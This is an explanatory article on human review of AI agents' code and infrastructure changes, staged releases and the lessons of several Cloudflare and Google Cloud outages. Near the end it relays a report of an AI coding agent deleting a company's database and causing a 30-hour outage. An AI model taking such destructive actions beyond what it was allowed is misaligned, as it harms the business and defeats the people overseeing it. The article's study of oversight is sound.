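# Human approval of AI-proposed code and infrastructure changes, and the lessons of global outages

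## How a proposed change reaches a live system

Human approval is a safeguard in which a person must accept an AI system's change to a running service before it takes effect. A change counts as AI-proposed if an AI system wrote all or most of it. The AI system is usually an agent, a program built on a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands by itself. An agent may change the software, the settings the software reads, or the description of the servers and networks that the software runs on. Companies required a colleague's approval for changes long before agents existed, and largely the same rule now applies to agents. It is unclear how much this rule protects services, because several global outages began with changes that had passed every required step and then reached the whole world in seconds.

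### One line of code, from proposal to rollback

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop asks a payment company's server to charge a card and stops waiting if no answer comes within two seconds. Customers complain about failed payments, so a developer, or an agent working for the developer, raises the limit to ten seconds.

The author makes the edit on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. According to *About pull requests*, a page in the manual of the widely used code-hosting service GitHub, colleagues then get a description, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines the change adds, removes or alters. Here the diff is one line with a 2 and one line with a 10. Google Cloud similarly gives its reviewers the change's purpose, the modified code, the tests and their results.

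Unit tests run a piece of code alone, with stand-ins for the other services it calls, while integration tests call the real services. The shop's change passes both because a payment service that responds promptly never comes near either limit.

The next step is approval, or sign-off, which is a person's decision to let the proposed change go ahead. For many changes, no one checks again after that. AWS (2021), in comments to the US standards agency NIST that reprint an article by its engineer Clare Liguori, described code review as the last manual check before a change reaches customers, with every later step running automatically. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 97% of the pipelines, or chains of automated steps, that deploy Meta's services in containers (isolated packages of running software) worked without manual intervention.

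Deployment puts the new version on live machines, and careful companies do it as a staged release. They give the change to a small share of machines or users first and widen it in steps. Between steps, an automatic health check tests error rates or other measures, and the release continues only if the check passes. If it fails, the system returns to its state before the change, which is called a rollback. At AWS the rollback is often under way by the time the on-call engineer starts work on the alarm. Staged releases are deliberately slow. A typical AWS change takes four or five business days to reach every region, and a Google Cloud rollout typically takes a week.

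Releases go out slowly, in stages, because test environments never quite match the live system, as Google's *Canarying Releases* explains, and releasing a change everywhere at once exposes every user to its defects. In the chapter's example, a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it handles, but receives only 5% of traffic, causes 1% of all requests to fail. Engineers call the share of users or systems that one faulty change can harm its blast radius, and a staged release keeps that share small while they check how the new version performs.

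Suppose each of the shop's servers receives 50 payments a second and can work on 200 requests at a time. The payment company normally answers in a tenth of a second, so about five payments are in progress at any moment under either limit. If the company stopped answering, waiting payments would build up to 50 × 2 = 100 under the old two-second limit, and the rest of the shop would keep working. Under the new ten-second limit, they would build up towards 50 × 10 = 500. The server would be full after four seconds, and pages unrelated to payments would fail too.

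The rate of payments, the ceiling of 200 and the payment company's problems that evening are all part of the deployed state, which consists of the software versions, data, settings and traffic that a change meets when it goes live. The diff doesn't contain any of this. AWS's sample checklist for reviewers covers whether the change will strain resources or limits, whether the other changes it depends on are already live, and whether a rollback would work, but the reviewer has to find the answers outside the diff. A staged release might also have missed this fault if the payment company happened to be working normally that week. Google Cloud acknowledges that some defects appear only in particular circumstances, and it tells engineers who respond to an incident to suspect recent rollouts first.

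### Why settings outrun software

The shop could have kept its time limit in a settings file. Raising the limit would then be a configuration change, a change to the settings or data that running software reads. A new setting only has to reach the machines, while new software has to be built and then installed on each one, usually with a restart.

The design of the deployment system determines how fast a change spreads. Engineers can measure the propagation time, which runs from when a change goes live on the first machine until it reaches nearly all of them. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that a new setting reached 90% of servers within seconds on the company's network, which filters and speeds up traffic for many websites. In the same period, the company's software releases went first to its own employees, then to customers on the free plan, and later to everyone else.

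There are decent reasons for the difference. A rule that blocks a new kind of attack is most useful in its first minutes. Speed also helps with repairs. Schaevitz (2017), a Google engineer, said in the talk *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice* that recovering from a bad change to live settings takes on the order of minutes, compared with hours for server software. But mistakes spread just as fast. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching setting at YouTube that staff were "pretty sure" was harmless, but that crippled the service for 13 minutes.

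Companies can release configuration changes in stages instead of delivering them instantly. AWS sends settings through the same kind of staged pipeline as code. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare decided that it rarely needed instant delivery, and by May 2026 it was releasing most of its internal configuration changes step by step with health monitoring.

### Servers described in a text file

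Engineers once set up servers and networks by hand. Many now describe the setup they want in a text file and use a tool to apply it, a practice called infrastructure as code. Engineers can therefore propose infrastructure changes in a pull request, and so can any agent that can edit text.

Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, is a common example of a tool that previews changes before making them. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that the tool reads the current state of the existing objects, compares it with the text file, and lists what it would create, alter or destroy to make them match. A small edit can require destroying an object. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user supplies a new value for one secret key. Terraform cannot update the object that depends on the key, so it must delete the object and build another, and the preview ends "Plan: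 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy." The object in the tutorial is only a randomly generated name, but replacing a database could produce the same summary line, and a reader who overlooked "1 to destroy" could approve the database's deletion.

The preview also leaves out some information. Values that will exist only after the change appear as "known after apply", secret values appear masked, and the tool hides unchanged attributes. HashiCorp warns that other changes made after a preview can make the final effect differ from it, and advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. A user can save a plan so that Terraform performs exactly the listed actions, but Terraform then applies them without a further prompt. The plan lists objects, so it can show that a server will disappear but not who relies on it.

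### Where a person approves an agent's work

The narrowest thing a person can approve is a single command. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The person sees the exact command just before it runs, but usually has little sense of how it fits into the larger task. These prompts come often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands may have been fine. Judging the prompts would require knowing their catch rate, the share of faulty or dangerous changes that a check stops.

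According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in recent versions now start by default in "auto mode", where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. The classifier blocks deployments to live systems and merges of pull requests that no human has approved, unless the user has configured or authorised otherwise. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the tool resumes asking the person for approval.

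A person can also approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes out what it intends to do, and normally cannot edit the source until the user agrees. xAI's *Plan Mode* works the same way, and the company recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring. Stopping a bad idea takes the least work at this stage, but there is no diff yet, so the person can judge only what the agent says it will do. Claude Code's approval screen includes an option to accept the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode. A user who chooses it may see nothing more until the work is done.

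The last of these points is the finished change in a pull request, which is the closest to traditional code review. GitHub's agent, Copilot, can write a pull request when asked. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the work does not count, so a second person has to review it. By default, the project's automated workflows also do not run until a person clicks to allow them, because they may have access to passwords and keys.

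GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approvals count toward the number a pull request requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. Where it is on, an approval in the project's history is no longer evidence that a person read the change.

### The argument against relying on approval

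The argument consists of three claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand.

Approval ends before the harm starts, so it cannot slow or undo a failure. The shop's reviewer finished days before the payment company stopped responding. The gap is shortest when a reviewer approves a single command, which may act on a live system at once, but even then the decision is over when the command begins. A reviewer can refuse a change that has no staged release or rollback, and those mechanisms then limit the damage if an approved change fails.

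Reviewers see the text of a change but not how it interacts with the deployed state. Grubic and colleagues found at Meta that known bugs in shared code affected about 14% of the executables (runnable programs) due for deployment. Shared code can sit more than ten layers below a service, and the service's owner may not know that a bug there matters. An automatic detector held those releases back, which a person reading the service's own diff would have had little chance to do. This limit on reviewers is a matter of degree, since an experienced engineer remembers much of the deployed state and can look up more.

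If AI agents write more changes and a person must approve each one, reviewers must either spend more hours reviewing or give each change less time. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reports that review, testing and deployment have increasingly become the limiting steps now that writing code is easy, and Meta (2026) says that faster developers need stronger safeguards. InfoQ was covering a product launch and Meta was introducing a podcast, and neither gives a count. Their accounts make a growing review load plausible, but the numbers have to come from review records.

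AI-written changes did not cause the outages that support the first two claims. Cloudflare, for instance, traces its November 2025 failure to an automatic update to its system for spotting bots, and its December failure to a change in a security tool. The November update delivered a data file that the network's software could not read, not code written by an agent. Applying these cases to agents is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe for how faults spread, because a delivery system that carries a bad setting worldwide in seconds will do so whoever wrote the setting, provided that agents' changes travel by the same route. It is much less safe for how often approval fails, because agents may make different mistakes from people, and reviewers may read their work with more or less suspicion than a colleague's.

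## Outage reports on changes that spread worldwide in seconds

On 2 July 2019 a new firewall rule cut Cloudflare's traffic by about 80% and replaced its customers' websites with error pages. This is the clearest public case of an approved change causing a global outage, because the company published the times of the merge, the tests and the deployment. Three outages in 2025, one at Google Cloud and two at Cloudflare, also began when a bad setting or data file spread worldwide almost at once. Their causes are well documented too, but it is much less clear whether anyone approved the changes.

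### The firewall rule of July 2019

Cloudflare's firewall checks each request to a customer's website against several thousand rules and blocks requests that look like attacks. The new rule targeted cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people will open. Graham-Cumming (2019), writing as the company's chief technology officer, described what followed in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*.

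The change was routine for the firewall team, which had handled 476 change requests in the previous 60 days, or about one every three hours. The new rule would also run at first in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall tries a rule on real traffic but blocks nothing. A reviewer's main worry about a firewall rule is probably that it will block legitimate visitors, and simulate mode prevents that. But the firewall still has to run the rule in simulate mode, and running it caused the outage.

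An engineer merged the approved pull request at 13:31 UTC. The automated tests passed at 13:37 and deployment began at 13:42. The first alert came three minutes later. Staff at first suspected a new kind of attack, but by 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall, and at 14:02 someone proposed switching it off worldwide. Doing so took another five minutes, partly because Cloudflare protects its internal control panel with its own products, which were down. Some staff had also lost access because a security feature disables the credentials of people who seldom use the panel. Traffic was back to normal at 14:09. Engineers turned the firewall back on at 14:52, after testing the repair in a single city.

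Cloudflare distributed firewall rules through Quicksilver, its system for sending settings to every machine, and 99% of changes arrived everywhere within 2.29 seconds. It released new software in stages, over hours or days. The standard procedure for rules allowed an immediate global push even when there was no emergency. Graham-Cumming wrote, with his own quotation marks, that everything up to the deployment was done "correctly".

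The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that describes text to look for. Graham-Cumming reduces the harmful part to `.*.*=.*`. The dot stands for any character and the star for any number of them, so the pattern means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The second "anything" looks redundant but harmless.

The danger comes from how the matching program searches. Given the text `x=x`, the program lets the first `.*` take all three characters. That leaves nothing to match the equals sign, so the program backs up, gives the last character to the second `.*`, and fails again. The sixth way it tries of dividing the text between the two leaves the equals sign in the right place. This process, called backtracking, takes 23 steps according to a debugging tool, which is trivial for a computer.

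The number of steps rises quickly as the text gets longer. It is 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three, and 555 with twenty. These figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign, so doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples the number of steps. If the formula continues to hold, a thousand x's would take just over a million steps. Text that doesn't match takes more steps, because the program tries every possibility before giving up. Twenty x's with no equals sign take 4,067 steps. Graham-Cumming also tried adding a semicolon to the end of the pattern, which would appear in a diff as one added character, and the count for the text with twenty x's after the equals sign rose from 555 to 5,353.

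Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a post on a blog about failures in complex systems, explains why reading the pattern more carefully might not have helped. A regular expression specifies what to find but leaves the method to the matching program, so its text alone does not show how long matching will take. The reader also has to know how that program works, and most programmers probably don't, though a specialist could have recognised the risk from the pattern's structure. The same pattern would have been far less dangerous in one of the matching programs that use a method Ken Thompson published in 1968, in which the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

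The reviewer would also have needed to know that, some weeks earlier, engineers rewriting part of the firewall to use less processor time had accidentally removed a protection against regular expressions that use too much of it. The tests could not reveal the loss because they sent a huge collection of requests to the firewall and checked that it blocked the right ones, but did not measure processor use. According to the logs, the test run took no longer with the faulty rule than without it.

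Graham-Cumming lists eleven faults that combined to cause or prolong the outage. One is that the rollback plan was too slow because it required building the whole firewall twice. The change ticket included the plan, so anyone checking the ticket could have confirmed that the plan existed without learning how long it would take.

Past experience may have made the reviewer less likely to catch the pattern. Surfing Complexity asks whether engineers at Cloudflare had written such patterns before, when the protection that was later lost still contained them. If so, reviewers would have approved similar rules many times without harm and wrongly learned that they were safe. Staff inspected all 3,868 rules by hand after the outage, which should have shown whether this had happened, but Graham-Cumming doesn't say how many other dangerous patterns they found.

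### Dormant code at Google Cloud

Cloudflare's rule skipped staged release. The faulty code behind Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 went through one, region by region, and passed.

The code belonged to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page kept by one of Google's customers, reprints the full incident report. On 29 May Google added a new quota check to Service Control. The check would run only after a certain change to the policy data. No such change occurred during the rollout, so the new code did not run and every region looked healthy.

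At about 17:45 UTC on 12 June, a policy record with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. Quotas apply globally, so the database copied the record to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no error handling for that case, so Service Control crashed. It restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, a post on the Surfing Complexity blog, Hochstein (2025) compares code that does not run during its rollout to a land mine that no one steps on. A health check measures only the code that runs. Longer pauses between regions would have helped only if the record that triggered the failure had arrived during one of them, but it arrived two weeks after the release.

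Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had built a "red button" to disable the new check and finished applying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. The large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because all the restarting copies of Service Control queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

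Outside records support Google's account of the timing. Google (2025) put the outage at three hours, from 17:49 to 20:49 UTC. GitLab, an affected customer, logged disruption from 17:50 to 20:46 (*Incident Review*, 2025). ThousandEyes, a monitoring company, detected trouble from about 18:00 to 20:40 (*Google Cloud Outage Analysis*, 2025). Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of all the status updates, lists a duration of 7 hours and 27 minutes because some services took longer to clear their backlogs.

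ThousandEyes found that the outage was uneven, with some regions answering normally while others returned errors to identical requests. Its analysts concluded that the bad data had spread at different rates. But they were watching applications such as Spotify and Fitbit from outside, and they also noted that services check permissions at different moments and handle a refusal differently. The uneven pattern is therefore compatible with Google's report that the record reached every region in seconds.

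It is unclear whether a person or a program wrote the record. In its preliminary account, Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update". The final version, which appeared about 17 hours later according to the timeline that Pingoru preserves, omits the word "automated" and states only that a policy change "was inserted". In that version, Google also reports that it froze "manual policy pushes" after the recovery. People evidently do make such changes by hand, but this doesn't establish that a person made this one. ThousandEyes also describes an automated update, but it attributes the description to Google, so it doesn't independently confirm it. If a program wrote the record, there may have been no human approval that could have failed on 12 June.

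### The generated file of November 2025

In Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, a program produced the faulty file. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a report by the company's chief executive, traces the file to a product that estimates whether a person or a bot sent each request. The product's machine-learning model reads this file, which lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses. A database query generated the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its entire network because bots change their tactics quickly.

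At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to the permissions in that database so that the system could apply limits and access rights to individual users instead of running everyone's queries through one shared account. The change also let users see the listings of a second set of underlying tables. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. It had previously found only one set of columns, but now it returned the same columns from both places and filled the file with duplicates.

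The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model was using about 60, so the limit had seemed high enough, but the oversized file exceeded it. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software could not deal with the resulting error and stopped serving requests. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

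The published figures are not quite consistent. Prince wrote that the file doubled in size and that it contained more than 200 features, but the model used 60 features, and twice that is 120. Either the query returned more than three times as many rows as before, or the file already held many more features than the model used.

The engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but this did little to limit the harm. Each time the query ran, it produced a bad file if it reached an updated part and a good file if it reached an old one, and either file was sent worldwide. The network failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. Releasing the first change gradually while delivering the resulting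 files instantly had made the fault harder to diagnose. It took until 14:24 to stop the bad files.

Cloudflare's own posts differ on how long the outage lasted. Prince puts the start at 11:20 in his opening and at 11:28 in his timeline, with most traffic flowing again at 14:30 and every service restored at 17:06. The main disruption therefore lasted either 3 hours 2 minutes or 3 hours 10 minutes, and the whole incident lasted more than five and a half hours. A month later Cloudflare gave the figure as about two hours and ten minutes. That is an hour less than the interval from 11:20 to 14:30, so it may be a subtraction error, though the company could have been counting a shorter phase. "About three hours" is the safest description of the main disruption. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* gives six hours, counting until the last service recovered.

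According to the article, it was also extremely hard to predict that the permission change would take down part of the network, and there is no good way to test such changes. The second claim may be too strong. A trial run of the feature-file query on one updated part of the database would have shown the duplicates. But someone would first have had to suspect that this query, which was part of a different product, depended on a listing that the change would lengthen.

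### The kill switch of December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reported that its engineers were rolling out a change in stages to let the firewall hold up to 1 megabyte of each request for inspection, up from 128 kilobytes. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off. They made this second change through the global configuration system, which does not roll changes out in stages.

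They used a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. The testing tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run a further set of rules. The kill switch correctly skipped that rule, but later code tried to read the rule's results and failed because an object it needed was missing. The bug had existed for many years without effect because no one had applied the kill switch to a rule of this type before.

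The change went live at 08:47 UTC and had spread worldwide by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They began reversing the change at 09:11 and finished at 09:12. The failure affected customers who used both the older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software and its managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

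Cloudflare reported that staff had used the kill switch to deal with several earlier incidents, and that this time they followed its well-defined standard procedure. As in July 2019, people did what the rules required. But in its December report, Cloudflare doesn't mention an approval or say whether the procedure required one.

The company had reason to distrust the global configuration system that delivered the change. It was already reviewing that system because of the November outage, and it had not finished the repairs that it believed would have contained the new failure. But the November list of repairs also included more global kill switches. An approver would have seen a request to use a well-tried safety mechanism to turn off an unneeded internal tool as a way to reduce risk.

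The three Cloudflare outages involved a firewall rule, a bot detector and a kill switch, all of which are safeguards. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the November failure as an example of a general pattern, in which safeguards in an already reliable system become a leading source of its worst failures. They help more than they hurt, but each one adds complexity. Hochstein calls the idea a conjecture and could not tell whether the Google outage fits it. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for reviewers, who can easily give a safety improvement less scrutiny than a new feature.

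### What an approver could have known

The table shows what was visible and what was missing in each case. The missing facts come from the companies' reports, but the places where someone could have found them are inferred from the causes.

| Outage | What an approver could have seen | The missing fact | Where someone could have found it | Does the report record an approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
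| Cloudflare, 2 July 2019 | The new pattern in a rule that would block nothing | The pattern could exhaust the processors, and the protection against this was gone | A timed test on long texts; the recent history of the firewall's code | Yes, before the merge at 13:31 |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | In May, a new quota check without error handling; in June, if anyone looked, a record with blank fields | The new check would crash on blank fields | A test of the new check with an incomplete record | No, for neither the code nor the record, and a program may have written the record |
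| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A change to database permissions | A query in another product would return duplicates and push its file over a fixed limit | The text of that query, or a trial run on an updated part of the database | No for the permission change; a program generated the file |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A request to turn off an internal tool with an established kill switch | Old code would fail if the switch met an "execute" rule | The code that collects the rules' results, or a trial on one server running the older software | No, only that staff followed the standard procedure |

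Only one of the four reports, the one on the July 2019 outage, records an approval. The other outages probably involved approvals too, since Google Cloud, for instance, normally has reviewers read modified code and its tests. The July 2019 outage is therefore the strongest evidence for the general claim that approved changes cause global outages.

An approver with unlimited time who knew exactly what to ask could have found each missing fact before the outage began, either in a file or through a fairly simple test. In practice, the relevant file belonged to another product or had not changed for years, and nothing in the change indicated that it mattered. This supports a weaker form of the view that reviewers cannot see how a change will interact with the deployed state. The information exists, but it is hard to find because no one knows where to look.

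Reviewers may have had a fair chance to stop three of these outages when the faulty code was submitted, weeks or years before the changes that triggered them. Google's quota check lacked error handling when its author submitted it. In both 2025 Cloudflare outages, the program failed at a line that assumed its input would always be valid. Cloudflare claimed in 2026 that both outages would have been "rejected merge requests" if it had enforced its new coding rules earlier. The company means the merge requests that introduced those lines, since the rules cover error handling and would not have blocked a permission change or a kill switch. In the July 2019 outage, by contrast, the triggering change itself contained the dangerous text.

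Hindsight makes that earlier chance look better than it was. In an ordinary week, a reviewer sees many lines that would fail on an input that never arrives. The December bug had been harmless for years, and the limit of 200 features was more than three times what the model needed. To pick out the few lines that will matter, a reviewer would have to know what other people will change later. A blanket rule against such lines avoids the guesswork but also rejects many that would never have caused trouble.

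### Limits of postmortems as evidence

A postmortem is an organisation's written account of an outage, its causes and the planned fixes. Postmortems are good evidence of how a fault spread, especially where customers' own logs confirm the times. But it is hard to judge from them how well approval works, because faults that reviewers stop cause no outage and so get no postmortem.

Suppose two companies each review 100 dangerous changes. Reviewers at the first stop 90 and reviewers at the second stop none, so the first company has ten outages and the second has 100. In both sets of postmortems, every dangerous change passed review, so someone who read only the postmortems would conclude that approval never works at either company. Calculating a catch rate requires the number of dangerous changes that reviewers rejected, which none of the four reports gives. The closest figure is Graham-Cumming's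 count of 476 change requests in 60 days, but it doesn't show how many of those requests reviewers rejected or sent back for correction.

The reports also don't show how often staged release catches faults. Graham-Cumming wrote that releasing new software to Cloudflare's employees first frequently catches them, but he gave no count. Nor do the reports show how risky each instantly delivered change is. Quicksilver was distributing about 350 changes a second in 2019, or about 30 million a day. Many were customers' changes to their own settings, and almost all must have been harmless, since Cloudflare had gone six years without a global outage.

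The company responsible for the failure also writes the account of it. According to Surfing Complexity, companies generally prefer to reveal less, because every detail gives critics something to use. Cloudflare is unusual in publishing so much, including a screenshot of the code that failed in November. This is partly why three of the four cases here are Cloudflare's, and it doesn't mean that its engineers are more careless than those at companies that publish a paragraph or nothing. Outsiders can check when a service went down and came back, as GitLab and ThousandEyes did, but not who approved which changes.

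Writing a report quickly can introduce errors. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Prince wrote the first draft of the November report at home on the evening of the outage. Colleagues then answered open questions in a shared document, and Cloudflare published the result less than 24 hours after the outage ended. That haste may explain the two starting times. Google's final report also came out the day after its outage, and Hochstein doubts that anyone can learn very much about an incident that quickly.

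Hochstein is also sceptical of claims about what would have prevented an outage. The report that Ventrata reprinted says that if the new quota check had been behind a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, Google would have caught the fault in staging, before it reached customers. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, given that the fault stayed hidden for two weeks in live use. The question is a good one, because a flag would have exposed the fault only if someone had turned it on and then supplied a record with blank fields. If engineers had finished turning it on everywhere before 12 June, the outcome would have been much the same. Cloudflare's remark about rejected merge requests is also an untested claim about what would have happened.

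For judging human approval, the most serious gap in the reports is the lack of information about the people involved. Surfing Complexity points out that the November report doesn't explain what the programmer was thinking when writing the line that failed, and that readers tend to assume sloppiness. According to *Questions for Cloudflare*, an outside critique on Entropic Thoughts, there are many descriptions of how Cloudflare acts on its systems but very few of how information about those systems gets back to the people and programs in control. Approvers depend on that information. The reports include even less about reviewers than about programmers. Graham-Cumming records that the July 2019 pull request was approved, but not how long the reviewer spent on it, whether the reviewer knew how regular expressions can fail, or whether anyone asked a question. Readers therefore can't tell whether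 a careful expert reviewed it or a colleague clicked the button after five seconds.

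## What approval time can and cannot buy

Postmortems leave open how much a longer review would have helped. Arithmetic can put rough limits on the answer. Over any period, the expected harm from a company's changes is:

expected harm = number of changes × share faulty × (1 − catch rate) × harm per escaped fault

The harm from a fault that gets past the reviewer is the share of traffic it affects, added up over the time until rollback. A fault that breaks half of all traffic for ten minutes therefore does as much harm as one that breaks all traffic for five. Extra approval time can improve only the share of faults the reviewer catches. A reviewer can insist on a staged release by asking a single question, without spending longer on the diff.

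Real values for these terms are scarce. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (2021) says the UK's financial regulator analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made in one year. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports 13,767 resulting incidents, or at most 1.4% of the changes. That share includes only the faulty changes that the firms' checks missed. If the checks stopped half of all faulty changes, up to 2.8% of the changes were faulty to begin with.

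The firms' change advisory boards, committees that vet major changes, approved over 90% of the changes they reviewed. As with Claude Code's prompts, we can infer little from a high approval rate about the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch. If 3% of major changes were faulty, a board that caught all of them would still approve 97%.

The calculations below assume that a reviewer catches half of all faults. The closest figure comes from *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which found, in data from training courses, that design reviews caught 53% of design defects. Those developers were checking their own work, so a colleague reading an unfamiliar diff could do better or worse.

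### The December outage in numbers

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 affected 28% of its traffic for 25 minutes, which equals 0.28 × 25 = 7 minutes of all traffic. (This is slightly too high, because the change took up to a minute to spread and another to reverse.)

Suppose Cloudflare had sent the change to 1% of its machines first, and an automatic rollback had finished after four minutes. This allows three minutes to detect the problem, as long as Cloudflare took to declare an incident, and one minute for the reversal, as long as it took once it began. The harm would have been 0.28 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.0112 minutes of all traffic, or about two-thirds of a second, which is 625 times less than in the actual outage. The small first stage accounts for a factor of 100 and the faster rollback for the remaining 6.25.

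To match this by review alone, a reviewer who now misses 50% of faults would have to miss only 0.08% (0.5 ÷ 625), and so catch 99.92%.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who check AI output. In the model, each additional minute of review catches a fixed proportion of the remaining errors, down to a floor of errors that no amount of review will find. If there were no floor and 30 minutes of review caught half of all faults, another 30 minutes would catch half of the rest, and catching 99.92% would take more than five hours per change. If even 1% of faults were undetectable by review, reviewers could never reach 99.92%. The true floor is probably higher for someone who reads only the diff, since the decisive facts in the 2025 outages were not in the diff.

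Adding approvers from outside the team may not help either. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports no evidence that more formal external review is associated with fewer failed changes.

### When the first stage looks healthy

The 625-fold reduction depends on the fault appearing on the first 1% of machines. December's fault did not affect Cloudflare's network in China or machines running the newer traffic software, so a first stage made up of either would not have revealed it. The fault in Google Cloud's quota check did not appear in any region during its rollout.

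Suppose that 80% of faults show at the first stage and the other 20% cause the full seven minutes of harm. The average harm is then 0.8 × 0.0112 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.41 minutes, so staging reduces harm only about fivefold. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from faults that the first stage missed, so shrinking that stage further would achieve almost nothing. Review alone could match this result with a catch rate of about 90%. On the earlier assumption, that would take roughly 100 minutes per change, which is slow but no longer absurd.

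The 80% is a guess. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes health checks that every code and configuration change at the company must pass, but it doesn't give the share of faults that the first stage catches. It does explain that the first stage misses some because, while some faults cause immediate crashes, others emerge only after hours of traffic, and a release cannot wait indefinitely with others queuing behind it. However, the calculation is pessimistic in assuming that later stages catch nothing. If a second stage on 10% of machines caught half of what the first had missed, again with rollback after four minutes, the reduction would be about tenfold.

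A small stage also makes faults harder to see. In the December example, errors on 1% of machines would have affected only 0.28% of the network's traffic, which could pass for ordinary noise. Google therefore recommends comparing the changed machines with unchanged ones instead of watching the total. Even if slow detection meant that rollback took an hour, the harm would be about 1/42 of that in the real outage, provided that the fault stayed within the first stage.

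Published models of staged release use much the same measure of harm. Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, calculate downtime by multiplying the share of users exposed to each failure by the average time to resolve it, and adding up the results. They also account for fewer users taking longer to find a fault, which the harm formula omits. In their example, 50 people test a program, 1,000 users receive it in the first stage, and 10,000 receive it at full release. They assume the first stage finds defects 20 times as fast as the testers do, and full release 200 times as fast.

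Staging helps less with faults that are rare or slow to appear. If a fault is discovered only after, say, 1,000 failed requests, those requests fail whether the change runs on 1% of machines for a day or on the whole network for a quarter of an hour. Staging then reduces only the harm done between discovery and rollback. It works best on faults like December's, where every affected request failed from the start.

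Some models base the size of each stage on a limit on harm. In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023), the company sets a maximum loss for the whole release and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. An algorithm then picks the largest next stage that stays within both limits, given the results so far. A 5% probability spread evenly over five stages leaves about 1% for each. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) uses a similar approach and gives the example of a company that wants to avoid losing trips from more than 1,000 users. Both aim for the fastest release within the limit, because delaying an improvement also causes a loss.

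### Actions that are hard to undo

Everything so far assumes that rollback ends the harm. But restoring the old software does not recover deleted data or undo a leak. If a change deletes a company's only database, all the harm happens at once. The change can't be tried on 1% of the database first, so the only useful check is one made before it runs.

A few such changes can account for most of the total harm. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays a startup founder's account of a deletion that caused a 30-hour outage. Suppose one escaped fault in 100 causes 30 hours of complete outage however the company releases it, and the other 99 resemble December's. Without staging, the average harm is 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 1,800 = 24.9 minutes. With a first stage that catches all the ordinary faults, it is 18.0 minutes. Staging therefore reduces the average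 harm by 28% rather than 625-fold, and only checks made in advance can reduce most of what remains.

An accident at Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking work, shows that approval and a trial run can both fail to prevent a mistaken deletion. In April 2022, engineers meant to remove an old app from customers' sites. Atlassian (2022) reports that the deletion script went through peer review and then ran successfully on 30 sites. For the next run, one team gave another a list of identifiers for whole sites instead of for the app. The system accepted either kind of identifier without a warning, and the script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

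The trial run had used an older, correct list, so it could not reveal the mistake. Monitoring raised no alert because the deletions followed a standard workflow. The first customer complained after eight minutes. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. Reviewers had checked which function the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. Spending more time on the same checks would not have helped, but looking up a single identifier from the new list probably would have.

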